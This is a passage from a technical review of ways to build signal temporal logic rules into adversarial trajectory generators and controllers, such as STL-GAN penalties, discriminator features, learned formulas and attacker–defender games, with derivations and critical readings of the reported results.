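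The penalty reduced the largest errors only for the very worst example, although Li and colleagues conclude that rules reduce them. At the 90th percentile, both errors rose by about 7%, so the penalty probably didn't help with most of the difficult cases. The mean average error rose by 3%, which may be chance, since the paper doesn't report variation between training runs. By comparison, adding the unicycle model to a generator that output positions directly lowered the mean average error from 3.08 to 2.83 metres.

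They also argue that the penalty over-corrects predictions that would otherwise have been accurate, and cite the smallest errors as evidence. The smallest average error rose from 0.18 to 0.22 metres, but the smallest final error fell from 0.05 to 0.03 metres, and each figure comes from a single example. The higher means and 90th percentiles are better evidence that the penalty made the model's predictions less accurate.

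The penalty's clearest effect was to reduce the variety of the generated paths. Li and colleagues generated 20 paths per scene, computed the covariance matrix of their final positions, and averaged its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) over the scenes. They describe this average as a distance from the mean, but a covariance of positions is in square metres. The average was 1.11 without the penalty and 0.67 with it. If most of the variation lies in one direction, these values correspond to standard deviations of about 1.05 and 0.82 metres. Both are small next to a final error of more than 6 metres, so even without the penalty, the generator produced much less variety than the uncertainty of its predictions warranted. The penalty narrowed the paths further, towards the lane centre. This makes it less likely that one of three predictions lands near the real path,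 which could explain part of the rise in error.

The missing gradient in the stop-area requirement may also explain the concentration near the lane centre. Where the fixed distance term determines the robustness, the penalty cannot train the generator to slow down a fast car, so it may have affected training mainly through the lane requirement.

Li and colleagues report no satisfaction rate for the generated trajectories. The 80.4% and 86% they give are rates for recorded driving, and their plots only relate robustness to prediction error. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the penalty made generated trajectories satisfy the rule more often. A predictor should ideally match the 86% rate in the validation data, whereas a planner should come as close to 100% as possible.

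Later work on nuScenes does measure satisfaction. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) reports the share of generated trajectories that satisfy the STL rules and the share of scenes with at least one trajectory that does. The second figure can be high even if most trajectories break the rules. One baseline is a variational autoencoder, another type of generative network, trained with an added loss for rule violations.

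Li and colleagues recommend the penalty for rules that drivers rarely break, such as staying on the road. For rules that drivers often break, such as speed limits, they prefer to give the formula to the discriminator.

### How many violations remain at the optimum

Li and colleagues do not analyse what the penalised generator would produce under ideal training, but this can be derived from the result for the ordinary GAN. The derivation below leaves out the distance term and the original predictor's loss.

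Suppose that in a given situation a share $p$ of the real trajectories violates the formula, all by the same amount $v$, and that a share $q$ of the generated trajectories does. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the penalty and $m=(p+q)/2$. With the best possible discriminator, the generator does best to copy the data within the satisfying group and within the violating group, so only $q$ remains to be chosen. Up to a constant, the loss is

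$$p\log\frac{p}{m}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-m}+q\log\frac{q}{m}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-m}+\lambda v q$$

The first four terms are twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two shares. The derivative with respect to $q$ is zero when

$$\log\frac{q}{m}-\log\frac{1-q}{1-m}=-\lambda v$$

Without a penalty, the solution is $q=p$. With $p=0.2$, close to the training data of Li and colleagues, $q$ falls to 0.1 at $\lambda v\approx 0.46$, to 0.01 at 2.45 and to 0.001 at 4.72. For small $q$ the solution is close to

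$$q\approx\frac{p}{2-p}\,e^{-\lambda v}$$

so each further tenfold reduction requires $\lambda v$ to rise by about 2.3, and no finite weight gives zero.

Because the generator's loss contains the term $\log(1-D)$, a finite penalty cannot completely eliminate a kind of violation that occurs in the data if the discriminator is optimal. If the generator stopped producing that violation, the optimal discriminator would return 1 for every trajectory containing it, since such a trajectory could only come from the data. Generating one would then give a loss of minus infinity, which outweighs any finite penalty. A trained discriminator does not reach exactly 1, so actual training could still eliminate a violation.

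The result changes with the loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommend in practice, where the generator minimises $-\log D$. This term cannot fall below zero, so the reward for fooling the discriminator is limited. At equilibrium, $q$ is exactly zero once

$$\lambda v>\log\frac{2-p}{1-p}$$

The table gives the values of $\lambda v$ needed for each violation share when $p=0.2$.

| Share of generated trajectories that violate | Generator minimises $\log(1-D)$ | Generator minimises $-\log D$ |
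|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 2.45 | 0.76 |
| 0.1% | 4.72 | 0.81 |
| 0 | no finite value | anything above 0.81 |

The loss of Li and colleagues contains $\log(1-D)$, so the middle column applies to their model. For a GAN that takes the scene as input, $p$ is the share of drivers who would break the rule in that scene. If that share is 90%, reducing the generated share to 10% takes $\lambda v\approx 2.2$ instead of 0.46. A weight that works well on average can therefore leave many violations in the scenes where real drivers most often break the rule. If no drivers break the rule in a scene, the optimum contains no violations at any weight, and the penalty only helps an imperfect generator reach that optimum.

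Real violations also differ in size. The same calculation for each trajectory separately gives the ratio of its generated to its real probability as

$$\frac{p_g(s)}{p_{\text{data}}(s)}=\frac{k}{2-k},\qquad k=C\,e^{-\lambda v(s)}$$

where the constant $C$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and is close to 1 if violations are rare. With $\lambda=1$ per metre, the generator would keep about 83% of the paths that exceed the lane limit by 10 centimetres, but less than 1% of those that exceed it by 4 metres. A penalty can therefore improve the average robustness a great deal without much effect on the satisfaction rate. One remedy is to penalise robustness below a positive margin instead of below zero. The smallest violations then carry a substantial charge, but so do trajectories that satisfy the formula narrowly.

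### A Wasserstein objective

Some GANs measure the difference between real and generated trajectories by the Wasserstein distance, which changes the balance completely. This distance is the smallest average displacement that would turn one distribution into the other. *Sig-Wasserstein GANs for Time Series Generation* (2021) gives the equivalent form used in training:

$$W_1(p_{\text{data}},p_g)=\sup_{\lVert f\rVert_{\text{Lip}}\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_g}[f(s)]$$

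The function $f$ replaces the discriminator. It can return any real number, but its values for two trajectories cannot differ by more than the distance between them.

Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ times the distance from a generated trajectory to the nearest satisfying one, and a real trajectory lies a distance $d$ outside the satisfying set. If the generator reproduces the real trajectory, the penalty is $\lambda d$. If it produces the nearest satisfying trajectory instead, the penalty is zero but the Wasserstein term rises by $d$. If it moves only a fraction $r$ of the way, the penalty and the rise in the Wasserstein term sum to $rd+\lambda(1-r)d$, which always lies between $d$ and $\lambda d$.

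The optimum therefore switches at $\lambda=1$. The generator copies every violation in the data when the weight is below 1 and moves them all to the boundary of the satisfying set when it is above 1. For example, if 20% of recorded cars drive outside the lane limit, the generator leaves them all there at a weight of 0.9 and moves them all onto the limit at 1.1. Raising the weight further does not change the optimum.

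A fifth of the generated cars would then drive exactly 2 metres from the lane centre, which real drivers do not do. These cars would also all violate the specification, because the predicate $2-d_{\text{lane}}>0$ is strict. Adding a margin to the penalty would prevent these violations, but the cars would still cluster at one distance, slightly closer to the lane centre.

The threshold weight also depends on how a path's robustness compares with its distance from the nearest satisfying path, since the two are not generally the same. Suppose a path on a straight road lies 0.5 metres outside the lane limit at all twelve steps. Its robustness is −0.5, but if the distance between two paths is the Euclidean distance over all their positions, it lies $0.5\sqrt{12}\approx 1.73$ metres from the nearest satisfying path. A robustness penalty would need a weight above $\sqrt{12}\approx 3.46$ to move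 it, whereas a path that leaves the lane at only one step needs a weight just above 1. With a weight of 2, training would therefore correct the path that leaves the lane once but not the one that stays outside it throughout.

### Penalties for discrete objects

GANs penalised with other logics provide the satisfaction figures that are missing for STL-GAN. Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks*, generated video game levels and molecules that had to obey rules written in propositional logic. Their generator outputs probabilities for the possible values of each part of the object, for example the type of each tile in a level. From these it is possible to compute the probability $P_g(\psi)$ that the whole object satisfies a formula $\psi$, and the penalty is its negative logarithm, which they call the semantic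 loss:

$$-\lambda\log P_g(\psi)$$

Before weighting, the semantic loss is 0.69 if half the probability falls on valid objects and 0.01 if 99% does. It depends on how often the output breaks the rule, while a robustness penalty also depends on how badly. The semantic loss cannot directly replace robustness in a trajectory GAN such as STL-GAN, because that generator returns one path for each latent input. The path satisfies the formula with probability 0 or 1, and neither value has a useful gradient.

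Adding up the probabilities of all valid objects one at a time would take too long. Di Liello and colleagues instead compile the formula into a compact circuit before training and discard it after training, so the penalty does not slow down generation. Some rules, such as requiring that a player can complete a level, are too complex to compile, so they first use another network to extract simpler properties. For this rule, they trained a network to predict which tiles a player can reach, applied the penalty to its predictions, and tested the finished levels with a program that played them.

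| Requirement | Share valid, without semantic loss | Share valid, with semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed pipes in Super Mario Bros levels | 47.6% | 83.2% |
| Playable levels, trained on level 1-3 | 9.8% | 71.6% |
| Playable levels, trained on level 3-3 | 13.0% | 62.3% |
| Chemically valid molecules | 97.4% | 96.6% |

Searching the ordinary GAN's latent inputs for playable levels gave similar shares, 65.9% and 64.2%, but took about 22 minutes per level instead of 40 milliseconds. For the molecule generator, which already received a reward for validity, the semantic loss mainly improved variety and chemical quality.

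These gains are much clearer than any in the STL-GAN results, but the task was different. The training levels came from the original game and were presumably almost all valid, so the penalty and the data favoured the same outputs. The ordinary GAN produced invalid levels because it had learned the data imperfectly. In STL-GAN, a fifth of the training data violated the rule, and the penalty worked against the adversarial term.

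Di Liello and colleagues state a proposition that their networks give zero probability to invalid objects, even if some training data are invalid. Their argument assumes that the weight $\lambda$ tends to infinity, but their experiments on game levels used weights of 0.2 and 0.01. Repeating the derivation above for the semantic loss, with the ordinary GAN objective, 20% invalid training data and $\lambda=0.2$, gives an optimum with about 14% invalid objects. The proposition therefore fails at ordinary weights, although the 14% figure does not predict the game-level results, which came from a Wasserstein GAN.

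When the penalty's weight $\lambda$ was large, the generator tended to leave out pipes, since a level without pipes contains no malformed ones, or to put them always in the same places. Di Liello and colleagues therefore trained without the penalty for the first 5,000 epochs (passes through the data), then raised its weight gradually. They chose the largest final weight that kept at least 80% of the usual number of pipe tiles. A trajectory generator could similarly satisfy a rule about safe overtaking by never overtaking, so the satisfaction rate should be reported with a measure of the behaviour the rule concerns. Di Liello and colleagues also advise checking every output before use in safety-critical applications.

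An extra generator input $c$, which is 0 or 1, lets users switch a constraint on or off after training. The penalty applies to the formula "$c$ if and only if $\psi$". A traffic model built this way could generate both drivers who obey a rule and drivers who break it, which would suit a predictor better than suppressing all violations.

### Degrees of truth

In *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network*, Upreti and Belle (2026) instead used a continuous score between 0 and 1. A logic tensor network assigns each predicate a degree of truth and combines these degrees with arithmetic. For example, it multiplies them for an "and", so two conditions that are each true to degree 0.9 combine to 0.81. The generator's penalty is $\lambda(1-S)$, where $S$ is the combined score for a batch of outputs. In their test on a simple two-dimensional Gaussian, they raised $\lambda$ from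 0.05 to 0.3 over the first 80 epochs.

They report scores of 0.916 for the Gaussian, 0.823 for points arranged around four grid centres, 0.817 for points on two rings and 0.978 for images of handwritten digits. These scores are average degrees of truth, not shares of valid outputs. In the Gaussian test, one condition requires a point to lie within 3 units of the origin along each axis. Its degree of truth is $\sigma(3-\lVert x\rVert_\infty)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so even a point at the origin scores only 0.95. Unlike robustness, the score has no value that separates satisfaction from violation.

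Their comparison runs also show that some of the scores are weak evidence of the penalty's effect. A Gaussian run without the logical constraints also scored 0.916. For the digits, removing the constraints changed a separate measure of quality only from 0.395 to 0.392. The digit predicates are small networks that the generator's training step also updates, so the loss can fall because the predicates return higher values for the same images. This cannot happen with an STL formula whose predicates are fixed.

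The grid experiment gives stronger evidence because it counts the points that fall in the target areas. All 1,000 points from the penalised GAN fell there, compared with 607 from the ordinary GAN, although the truth score was only 0.823. A measure of how well the points covered the grid fell from 0.745 to 0.638, and to 0.179 in a run that introduced the penalty faster. As in STL-GAN, outputs became less varied as the rule took effect. A run with the logic component but no constraints put 57 points in the target areas, far fewer than the ordinary GAN, so part of the difference between runs probably has causes other than the constraints.

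A follow-up, *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (Upreti and Belle, 2026), examines why such penalties fail for some requirements. It scores the condition $b>a$ as $\sigma((b-a)/s)$, where $s$ is a chosen width. This function is nearly flat unless $a$ and $b$ are within about $s$ of each other, so only outputs near the boundary $a=b$ have a useful gradient. If typical values of $a$ and $b$ are much larger than the differences between them, few outputs are that close. In one of the paper's datasets, two molecular energies must be in a fixed order but differ by about a hundred-thousandth of their typical size.

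A robustness penalty avoids this flat region because its slope with respect to $b-a$ is the same however large the violation is. The choice of units still determines which violated condition receives the gradient.

Upreti and Belle also tested a layer that moves every invalid output to the nearest permitted value. With this layer in the training loop, nearly all outputs for such difficult conditions ended up on the boundary. All were valid, and the usual statistics for each variable matched the data, but the differences between variables were wrong. The optimum of the Wasserstein objective above has the same fault for every trajectory that would otherwise violate the formula.

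They instead have the generator output $a$ and a free number $u$, and compute $b=a+\log(1+e^u)$. The added term is always positive, so $b>a$ holds for every output, and the discriminator can compare $u$ with the corresponding numbers for real data. This is a hard constraint, like the unicycle model in STL-GAN. The method covers systems of linear inequalities, which can express a straight lane but not a requirement to keep 2 metres from an obstacle on either side.

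### Later use of STL in training losses

GANs with an STL term in the generator's loss are still rare. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists many GANs for predicting motion but describes only STL-GAN as using STL. Two later methods combine STL with adversarial training in other ways. In *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) learn an STL formula from demonstrations and use it as the discriminator. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a generator that looks for inputs that make a system violate its specification.

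Researchers have also used this loss to train other kinds of network. In *Bridging Perception and Planning*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a factory-robot planner that outputs a trajectory from camera images and an STL formula. Their loss combines the error in reproducing example trajectories with the robustness of the output. They report higher STL satisfaction than with simpler versions of the same network, but they still pass the planned trajectories through a rule-based safety filter. For models that generate a sequence one element at a time, *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) finds that most methods impose temporal rules during generation and only a few use a training loss.

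## Giving the formula to the discriminator

A robustness penalty makes the formula a requirement, so every violation counts as a fault. This suits a planner, but a predictor has to account for drivers who break the rules. If it predicts that every driver will slow down at a crossing, a planner that relies on it might pull out in front of one who doesn't. A predictor should instead use the rule as evidence about which paths are plausible, and its predicted paths should break the rule about as often as real drivers do.

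The discriminator already estimates plausibility, so in their second method Li and colleagues leave the penalty out of the generator's loss and give the formula's scores to the discriminator as extra inputs.

### Syntax-tree features

The extra inputs are the robustness traces of every node in the formula's syntax tree. The lane and stop-area rule has seven nodes: three predicates, the implication, two "always" operators and the "and" that joins them. Over twelve time steps, their traces contain 84 numbers. One part of the discriminator encodes the path and the scene. The discriminator's final layers combine this encoding with the 84 numbers to estimate the probability that the path is real.

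The traces of the formula's smaller parts contain information that the whole formula's score does not. When the fixed distance to a stop area determines that score, the penalty has no gradient with respect to the speed. But the speed predicate has its own trace, with a value of −4 for a car driving at 5 metres per second. The discriminator can use that value to pass a gradient to the generator's speed output.

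Li and colleagues point out that the scores add no new information, since the path and the scene fully determine them. The scores compactly summarize facts that a discriminator might not learn to extract from a map and 20,000 example paths.

The traces also overlap. The score of an "and", for instance, always equals the score of one of its parts, so the discriminator could learn to use a few prominent traces and ignore the others. To discourage this, Li and colleagues randomly switch features off during training, a technique called dropout:

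$$f_\varphi = d_T\,\left[\,d_1 f_1,\; d_2 f_2,\; \dots,\; d_N f_N\,\right]$$

Here $f_n$ is the trace of node $n$, and each $d_n$ is randomly 0 or 1. The factor $d_T$ is also 0 or 1, and it switches off the whole tree when it is 0, so the discriminator must assess some paths without any information about the rule.

In a search over dropout rates, the prediction error was lowest when both rates were 0.6. At those rates, each trace reaches the discriminator only 16% of the time ($0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$). Results were worse when the features were never dropped and when they were always dropped. Li and colleagues expect lower rates to work better on data that satisfy the rule more closely.

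### Why the violation rate approaches that of the data

The scores are determined by the path and the scene, so they do not change the best possible discriminator or the theoretical optimum of the GAN. The generator still does best when its paths have the same distribution as the real ones in every scene, including the same share of violations.

A simplified discriminator shows what pulls the generator towards that share. Suppose it receives only one fact about each path, whether the path satisfies the formula. If a share $p$ of real paths and a share $q$ of generated paths violate the formula, the best discriminator returns

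$$\frac{p}{p+q}\;\text{ for a violating path},\qquad \frac{1-p}{(1-p)+(1-q)}\;\text{ for a satisfying path.}$$

The table gives these values when 20% of real paths violate the formula.

| Share of generated paths that violate | Value for a violating path | Value for a satisfying path | Effect on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.62 | fewer violations |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | no change |
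| 5% | 0.80 | 0.46 | more violations |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.44 | more violations |

The generator lowers its loss by producing more of whichever kind of path gets the higher value from the discriminator, so its share of violating paths settles at 20%, the same as in the real data. If it produces too few violations, a violation becomes strong evidence that a path is real, and the generator can lower its loss by producing more of them. If the discriminator also receives the scene as input, the shares match at each crossing and not only overall.

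STL-GAN departs from this ideal because its discriminator trains on the generated path closest to the recording, out of three. Suppose that this closest path breaks the rule whenever the recorded driver did and at least one of the three paths does, and obeys it whenever the recorded driver did and at least one of the three does. The share of violations among the closest paths then equals the real share $p$ when

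$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/3}$$

For $p=0.2$ this gives $q\approx 0.39$. The discriminator would thus accept a generator that breaks the rule almost twice as often as real drivers do. The calculation leaves out the distance term in the generator's loss and the limits of real networks, so it shows a bias in the method but does not predict the actual rate.

### Results of the feature method

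Li and colleagues tested the features on the same nuScenes data and with the same best-of-three scoring as the penalty.

| Measure | Without the rule | With the features |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, mean (m) | 2.83 | 2.53 |
| Average error, 90th percentile (m) | 5.99 | 5.44 |
| Average error, worst example (m) | 20.07 | 18.73 |
| Final error, mean (m) | 6.33 | 5.74 |
| Final error, 90th percentile (m) | 14.37 | 12.98 |
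| Final error, worst example (m) | 45.57 | 43.81 |
| Spread of final positions | 1.11 | 0.83 |

All the errors fell, with the mean average error down by 11%, whereas the penalty had raised it by 3%. The 90th percentiles fell by 9–10%, so the features helped with difficult cases generally, not only the worst one. The comparison favours giving the rule to the discriminator as evidence over using it as a penalty, although Li and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs. They also describe only a training set and a validation set, so they probably chose the dropout rates on the same examples that produced the final figures, which would make the method look slightly better than it is.

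The features still reduced the spread of the predictions by a quarter, compared with 40% for the penalty. Ideal training would have increased the spread, since the original generator already produced too little variety. The features may therefore have pulled predictions towards lawful paths. Only measuring the share of generated paths that satisfy the formula would settle this.

Individual scenes suggest that the model did not simply learn to produce paths that follow the rules. Near one stop area, some of its predicted cars slowed down and others drove through. In another scene, the model accurately predicted the path of a real driver who neither slowed down nor kept to the lane. Some of its other predictions followed the rules but were wrong, such as a path that kept to the lane centre at the wrong speed.

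Li and colleagues also found that both rule-based models made smaller errors on paths with higher robustness, and that this pattern was weaker in models trained without the rule. They conclude that the rule-based models learned to use the rule for prediction. But a model that had only learned to favour paths that follow the rule would show the same pattern, since it would predict well whenever the driver followed the rule.

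Another way to include a rule in a predictor is to use a cost map, which assigns a penalty to each place on the road. Li and colleagues built one for each half of their rule and used them in an existing predictor, the policy anticipation network. Its mean average error was 3.29 metres, the highest in the comparison. They attribute this to the network's first stage, which uses only the car's past motion, not the map or other road users, and to its sensitivity to the relative scale of the two cost maps. The network also makes only one prediction per scene, so best-of-three scoring favoured the other predictors.

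These results fit the advice of Li and colleagues to use a penalty for rules that drivers rarely break and features for rules they often break. If drivers in the data almost never break a rule, both methods have nearly the same optimum, and the penalty gives a more direct gradient. But their experiment does not test the advice, because it uses only one formula, which combines a lane rule with a speed rule.

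*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) also treats rules as evidence. Its model starts from a prior based on static traffic rules, then accounts for how the vehicles interact. Its predictions become more uncertain where those interactions matter most.

### Features combined with an unlikelihood loss

*FCUS* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) combines rule features with a loss that directly discourages violations. The method adds a discriminator to an existing trajectory predictor such as AutoBots. A rule checker scores each predicted and recorded path, and the discriminator receives the paths with their scores. The checker also picks out predicted paths that break the rules, and the model trains on these as negative examples with an unlikelihood loss.

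An unlikelihood loss lowers the probability that a model assigns to bad examples, whereas ordinary likelihood training raises the probability of recorded ones. For an outcome with probability $u$, the usual form is $-\log(1-u)$, which equals 0.11 at $u=0.1$ and 2.3 at $u=0.9$. This form can't be applied directly to trajectories because a probability density over continuous positions can exceed 1, which makes the logarithm undefined. Wang and colleagues therefore use a version for continuous outputs.

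With the features alone, an ideally trained generator would break the rule as often as real drivers do. The unlikelihood loss penalizes rule-breaking samples, which pushes the rate lower. For example, if 20% of real paths violate the rule and $-\log(1-q)$ is added to the ordinary GAN objective with a weight of 1, the optimal share of generated violations is about 5%. The loss in FCUS has a different form, so this figure only illustrates the direction of the effect. Using the features and the loss together makes sense when a predictor's violations are mostly its own errors, but less so when real drivers often break the rule.

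Wang and colleagues illustrate the result with a turning scene from nuScenes. AutoBots and the combined model both make reasonable predictions at first. As the car nears the corner, AutoBots produces several paths that break the rules, while the combined model is more reliable. A single scene cannot show how much the violation rate changed, or which of the two additions was responsible.

### A discriminator that is itself a formula

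In both of these methods, a person writes the rule before training. Liu and colleagues instead learn a formula from demonstrations and use it in place of the discriminator. Their generator is a policy, a network that chooses a robot's or car's controls at each step. Its trajectories vary because the starting positions and surroundings vary, and it needs no latent input.

An inference network learns an STL formula that expert trajectories satisfy and other trajectories violate. If the data include only expert trajectories, a policy with random weights supplies the first negative examples. Training then alternates between two steps:

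1. The inference network adjusts its formula to separate the positive examples from the negative ones.
2. With the formula fixed, the policy learns to produce trajectories with high robustness. The gradient runs from the robustness score through the formula and a known model of the vehicle's motion to the policy's weights.

After each round, Liu and colleagues run the policy from new starting states, label the resulting trajectories negative and add them to the data. If the policy has exploited a gap in the formula, the next formula must exclude what it did. They stop when the inference network can no longer separate the two groups without error. (In games where an attacker chooses disturbances, the opponent makes the policy's task harder, whereas this opponent only learns to recognise the policy's trajectories.)

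In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to visit region A or region B, then go to region C, and avoid an obstacle throughout. The data were 300 expert trajectories of 20 steps. After four rounds, the formula was

$$\left(\Diamond_{[2,14]}(d_A<1.5)\;\vee\;\Diamond_{[4,12]}(d_B<0.86)\right)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[12,20]}(d_C<0.69)$$

where $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ are the robot's distances from the centres of the three regions. Liu and colleagues report that the final policy completed the task, but it went to region B from every starting position. They explain that it could not gain robustness by choosing different regions from different starts.

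If the policy never visited region A, an ordinary discriminator would return a high value for paths through A, as the table above shows for rare violations. The learned formula instead acts as a requirement, even though it comes from evidence, because a fixed formula gives a path the same score however often the policy produces it. The policy therefore has no reason to match the experts' frequencies.

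The second experiment used Carla, a driving simulator. A car approaches an unmarked crosswalk in fog, and another car in the next lane blocks its view of any pedestrian. It has to infer from the other car's speed whether someone is crossing. The data contained 800 trajectories, half of them good examples and half bad. In the bad ones, the car stopped for no pedestrian or failed to slow down for one. After three rounds, the formula was

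$$
\begin{aligned}
&\left(\Box_{[45,47]}(v_o>2.35)\wedge\Box_{[20,57]}(v_e>1.31)\wedge\Box_{[24,46]}(v_e<5.55)\right)\\
\vee\;&\left(\Diamond_{[42,55]}(v_o<2.94)\wedge\Diamond_{[20,57]}(v_e<0.01)\wedge\Box_{[24,46]}(v_e<5.55)\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of the controlled car and $v_o$ that of the other car. The first line means that if the other car keeps moving, the controlled car should keep moving too. The second means that if the other car slows down, the controlled car should stop at some point. Both lines limit its speed in the middle of the run.

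The speed limit of 5.55 came from the alternating training. After the first round, the policy drove so fast that it stopped far ahead of the other car when a pedestrian was crossing. The original negative examples contained no such behaviour. Once the policy's own trajectories became negative examples, the inference network learned a formula that excluded this behaviour.

### Editing the formula

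An advantage of a learned formula over an ordinary discriminator is that a person can change it. Liu and colleagues added a general speed limit to the crosswalk formula by joining it with an "and":

$$\Box_{[0,57]}\left(v_e\le 10\;\wedge\;v_e>-1\right)$$

They then imagined roadworks that lower the limit to 4. The expert demonstrations exceed this limit, so copying them would not teach the policy to obey it. After the researchers replaced 10 with 4 and retrained the policy, its sampled trajectories kept to the new limit and still followed the learned rules about stopping. STL-GAN's features do not allow similar control, because its discriminator would still reward the generator for driving as fast as the recorded drivers.

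Edits can also conflict with the learned part of the formula. With a speed limit of 1, a car could never satisfy the formula's first line, which requires a speed above 1.31. If the other car never slowed down, no trajectory would satisfy the whole formula.

The evidence from both experiments consists of sampled trajectories and simulator images. It shows that the method can work in two small settings, but it does not include a satisfaction rate over many runs.

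### Whether an inferred formula states what is safe

An inferred formula separates good examples from bad ones, but it may not capture everything that makes the good examples safe. In the robot experiment, every demonstration avoids the obstacle, but the final formula has no condition requiring this, so a path straight through the obstacle can satisfy it. Liu and colleagues explain that the other conditions were enough to classify the data and that their method favours simple formulas. The formula also does not require the correct order of visits, since a robot that reaches region C at step 12 and region A at step 14 satisfies it.

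The crosswalk formula has more dangerous gaps. A car satisfies the second line if its speed drops below 0.01 at a single step, even if it then drives into the crosswalk while the pedestrian is still there. The first line depends on the other car's speed only from step 45 to step 47. If the other car brakes for a pedestrian at step 48, the controlled car can keep driving and still satisfy the formula. In the recorded data, the other car always meets exactly one of the two conditions on its speed, so the inference network had no example of this case to learn from.

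Alternating training closes these gaps only when the policy exploits them during training, as happened with the excessive speed. The robot's final policy completed its task without a condition about the obstacle in the formula, so training on its trajectories did not lead the inference network to add one. The omission could matter if someone moved the obstacle or edited the formula and retrained the policy.

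Demonstrations can also make a formula too permissive or too strict. If cars roll past a crossing in 20% of the demonstrations, and every demonstration counts as a good example, a formula that accepts them all cannot require drivers to slow down there. Conversely, the limit of 5.55 comes from the speeds in one set of simulated runs, and a faster car would not necessarily be unsafe.

A person who knows the missing rule can add it, as Liu and colleagues did with the speed limit, but must first notice that it is missing. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, criticise existing methods for producing explanations of robot policies that tend to be long, inconsistent and too loose to be informative. Even a correct formula may be hard to check by reading. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*,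 cite earlier work in which people could not use formal specifications to validate even simple robot behaviour, however the researchers presented them. It is therefore better to write down safety conditions such as "always stay clear of the obstacle" before training than to rely on a reviewer to notice that the learned formula lacks them.

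## Adversarial games in which robustness is the payoff

Even when the formula is right, a trained network may violate it in situations that training did not cover. One remedy is to search for such situations during training and train on them. Researchers call this adversarial training, but the adversary has a different role from the discriminator in a GAN.

A discriminator, like the learned formula that Liu and colleagues use in its place, compares generated trajectories with recorded ones. The other kind of adversary needs no recordings and is trained to choose conditions, such as the braking of the car ahead, that make the network violate the specification. A generator that perfectly copies real drivers, including those who run red lights, would pass the discriminator's test but do poorly against an adversary whose payoff is robustness. That adversary would not penalize a car for jerky,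 unnatural driving that obeys every rule, although a discriminator would.

### A controller trained against a hostile environment

Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set up a game between two networks. At each time step the attacker receives the current state and a random latent input, and outputs the environment's next action. The defender receives the state and outputs the control action. A known model of the system then computes the next state. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and the payoff is the robustness of the resulting trajectory:

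$$\min_{\theta_{\text{att}}}\;\max_{\theta_{\text{def}}}\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-h} R\left(s_t,\dots,s_{t+h-1}\right),\qquad R=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{att}}$ and $\theta_{\text{def}}$ are the weights of the two networks, $\rho_i$ is the robustness of requirement $i$ on a short window of $h$ steps, and $\alpha_i$ is the importance of that requirement. The sum runs over every window in a trajectory of $H$ steps. In the experiments $H=40$ and $h=10$, with 0.05 seconds per step, so each two-second trajectory contains 31 overlapping half-second windows. Training starts from a random state, updates the attacker once to lower the payoff, and then updates the defender twice to raise it.

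Bortolussi and colleagues normalise the variables, so that no quantity dominates merely because of its units, and then add up the robustness of the requirements. They also sum over the windows, so that one bad stretch does not count against a controller that does well elsewhere. However, a positive payoff then no longer implies satisfaction, and the attacker may lower the payoff more by making every window slightly worse than by causing a failure. For example, if all 31 windows have a robustness of 0.5, an attack that lowers them all to 0.2 reduces the payoff from 15.5 to 6.2 without violating anything. An attack that causes a violation of −0.2 at one time step affects at most the ten windows containing that step, and leaves a payoff of 8.5. The game therefore rewards the attacker more for the harmless attack. For their tests, Bortolussi and colleagues instead checked each requirement separately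 over the whole trajectory.

The order of the minimum and maximum also matters. As written, the defender's weights can depend on the attacker's, but an engineer has to fix a controller before knowing what the environment will do. The engineer's problem has the maximum on the outside, and its value can be lower because every attacker might have some defender that beats it even if no single defender beats them all.

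One case study uses a cart that moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The attacker sets the track's friction and moves a target that the cart must follow, while the defender sets the force on the cart. The specification limits the pole's angle and the cart's distance from the target. Bortolussi and colleagues simulated ten seconds from each of 1,000 random starting states, and the defender had positive robustness in every case. A conventional robust controller did worse overall and violated the specification in a few cases, although its low control rate of 20 updates per second may have put it at a disadvantage. The defender's force switched rapidly back and forth, which the payoff did not penalize.

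In another case study, the attacker drives the leading car and the defender drives the following car, which must keep its distance within limits. Across 1,000 random starts, the defender generally had much higher robustness than a conventional controller. Both controllers stayed within the limits in an example where the leader ignored the follower, so the defender's advantage may be confined to hostile leaders. The defender also used energy inefficiently, despite a requirement to limit consumption. That requirement had a weight of only 0.02, compared with 0.98 for distance.

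These tests used the same attacker that the defender had trained against. It had a single layer of ten neurons, and Bortolussi and colleagues tuned the number of updates by hand so that the attacker was challenging but the defender could still learn a safe controller. The results show that the defender can handle this attacker, which is weaker evidence than success against a new one. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their controller has no worst-case guarantee and suggest adding a shield, a separate component that overrides unsafe actions.

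### Searching for failures during training

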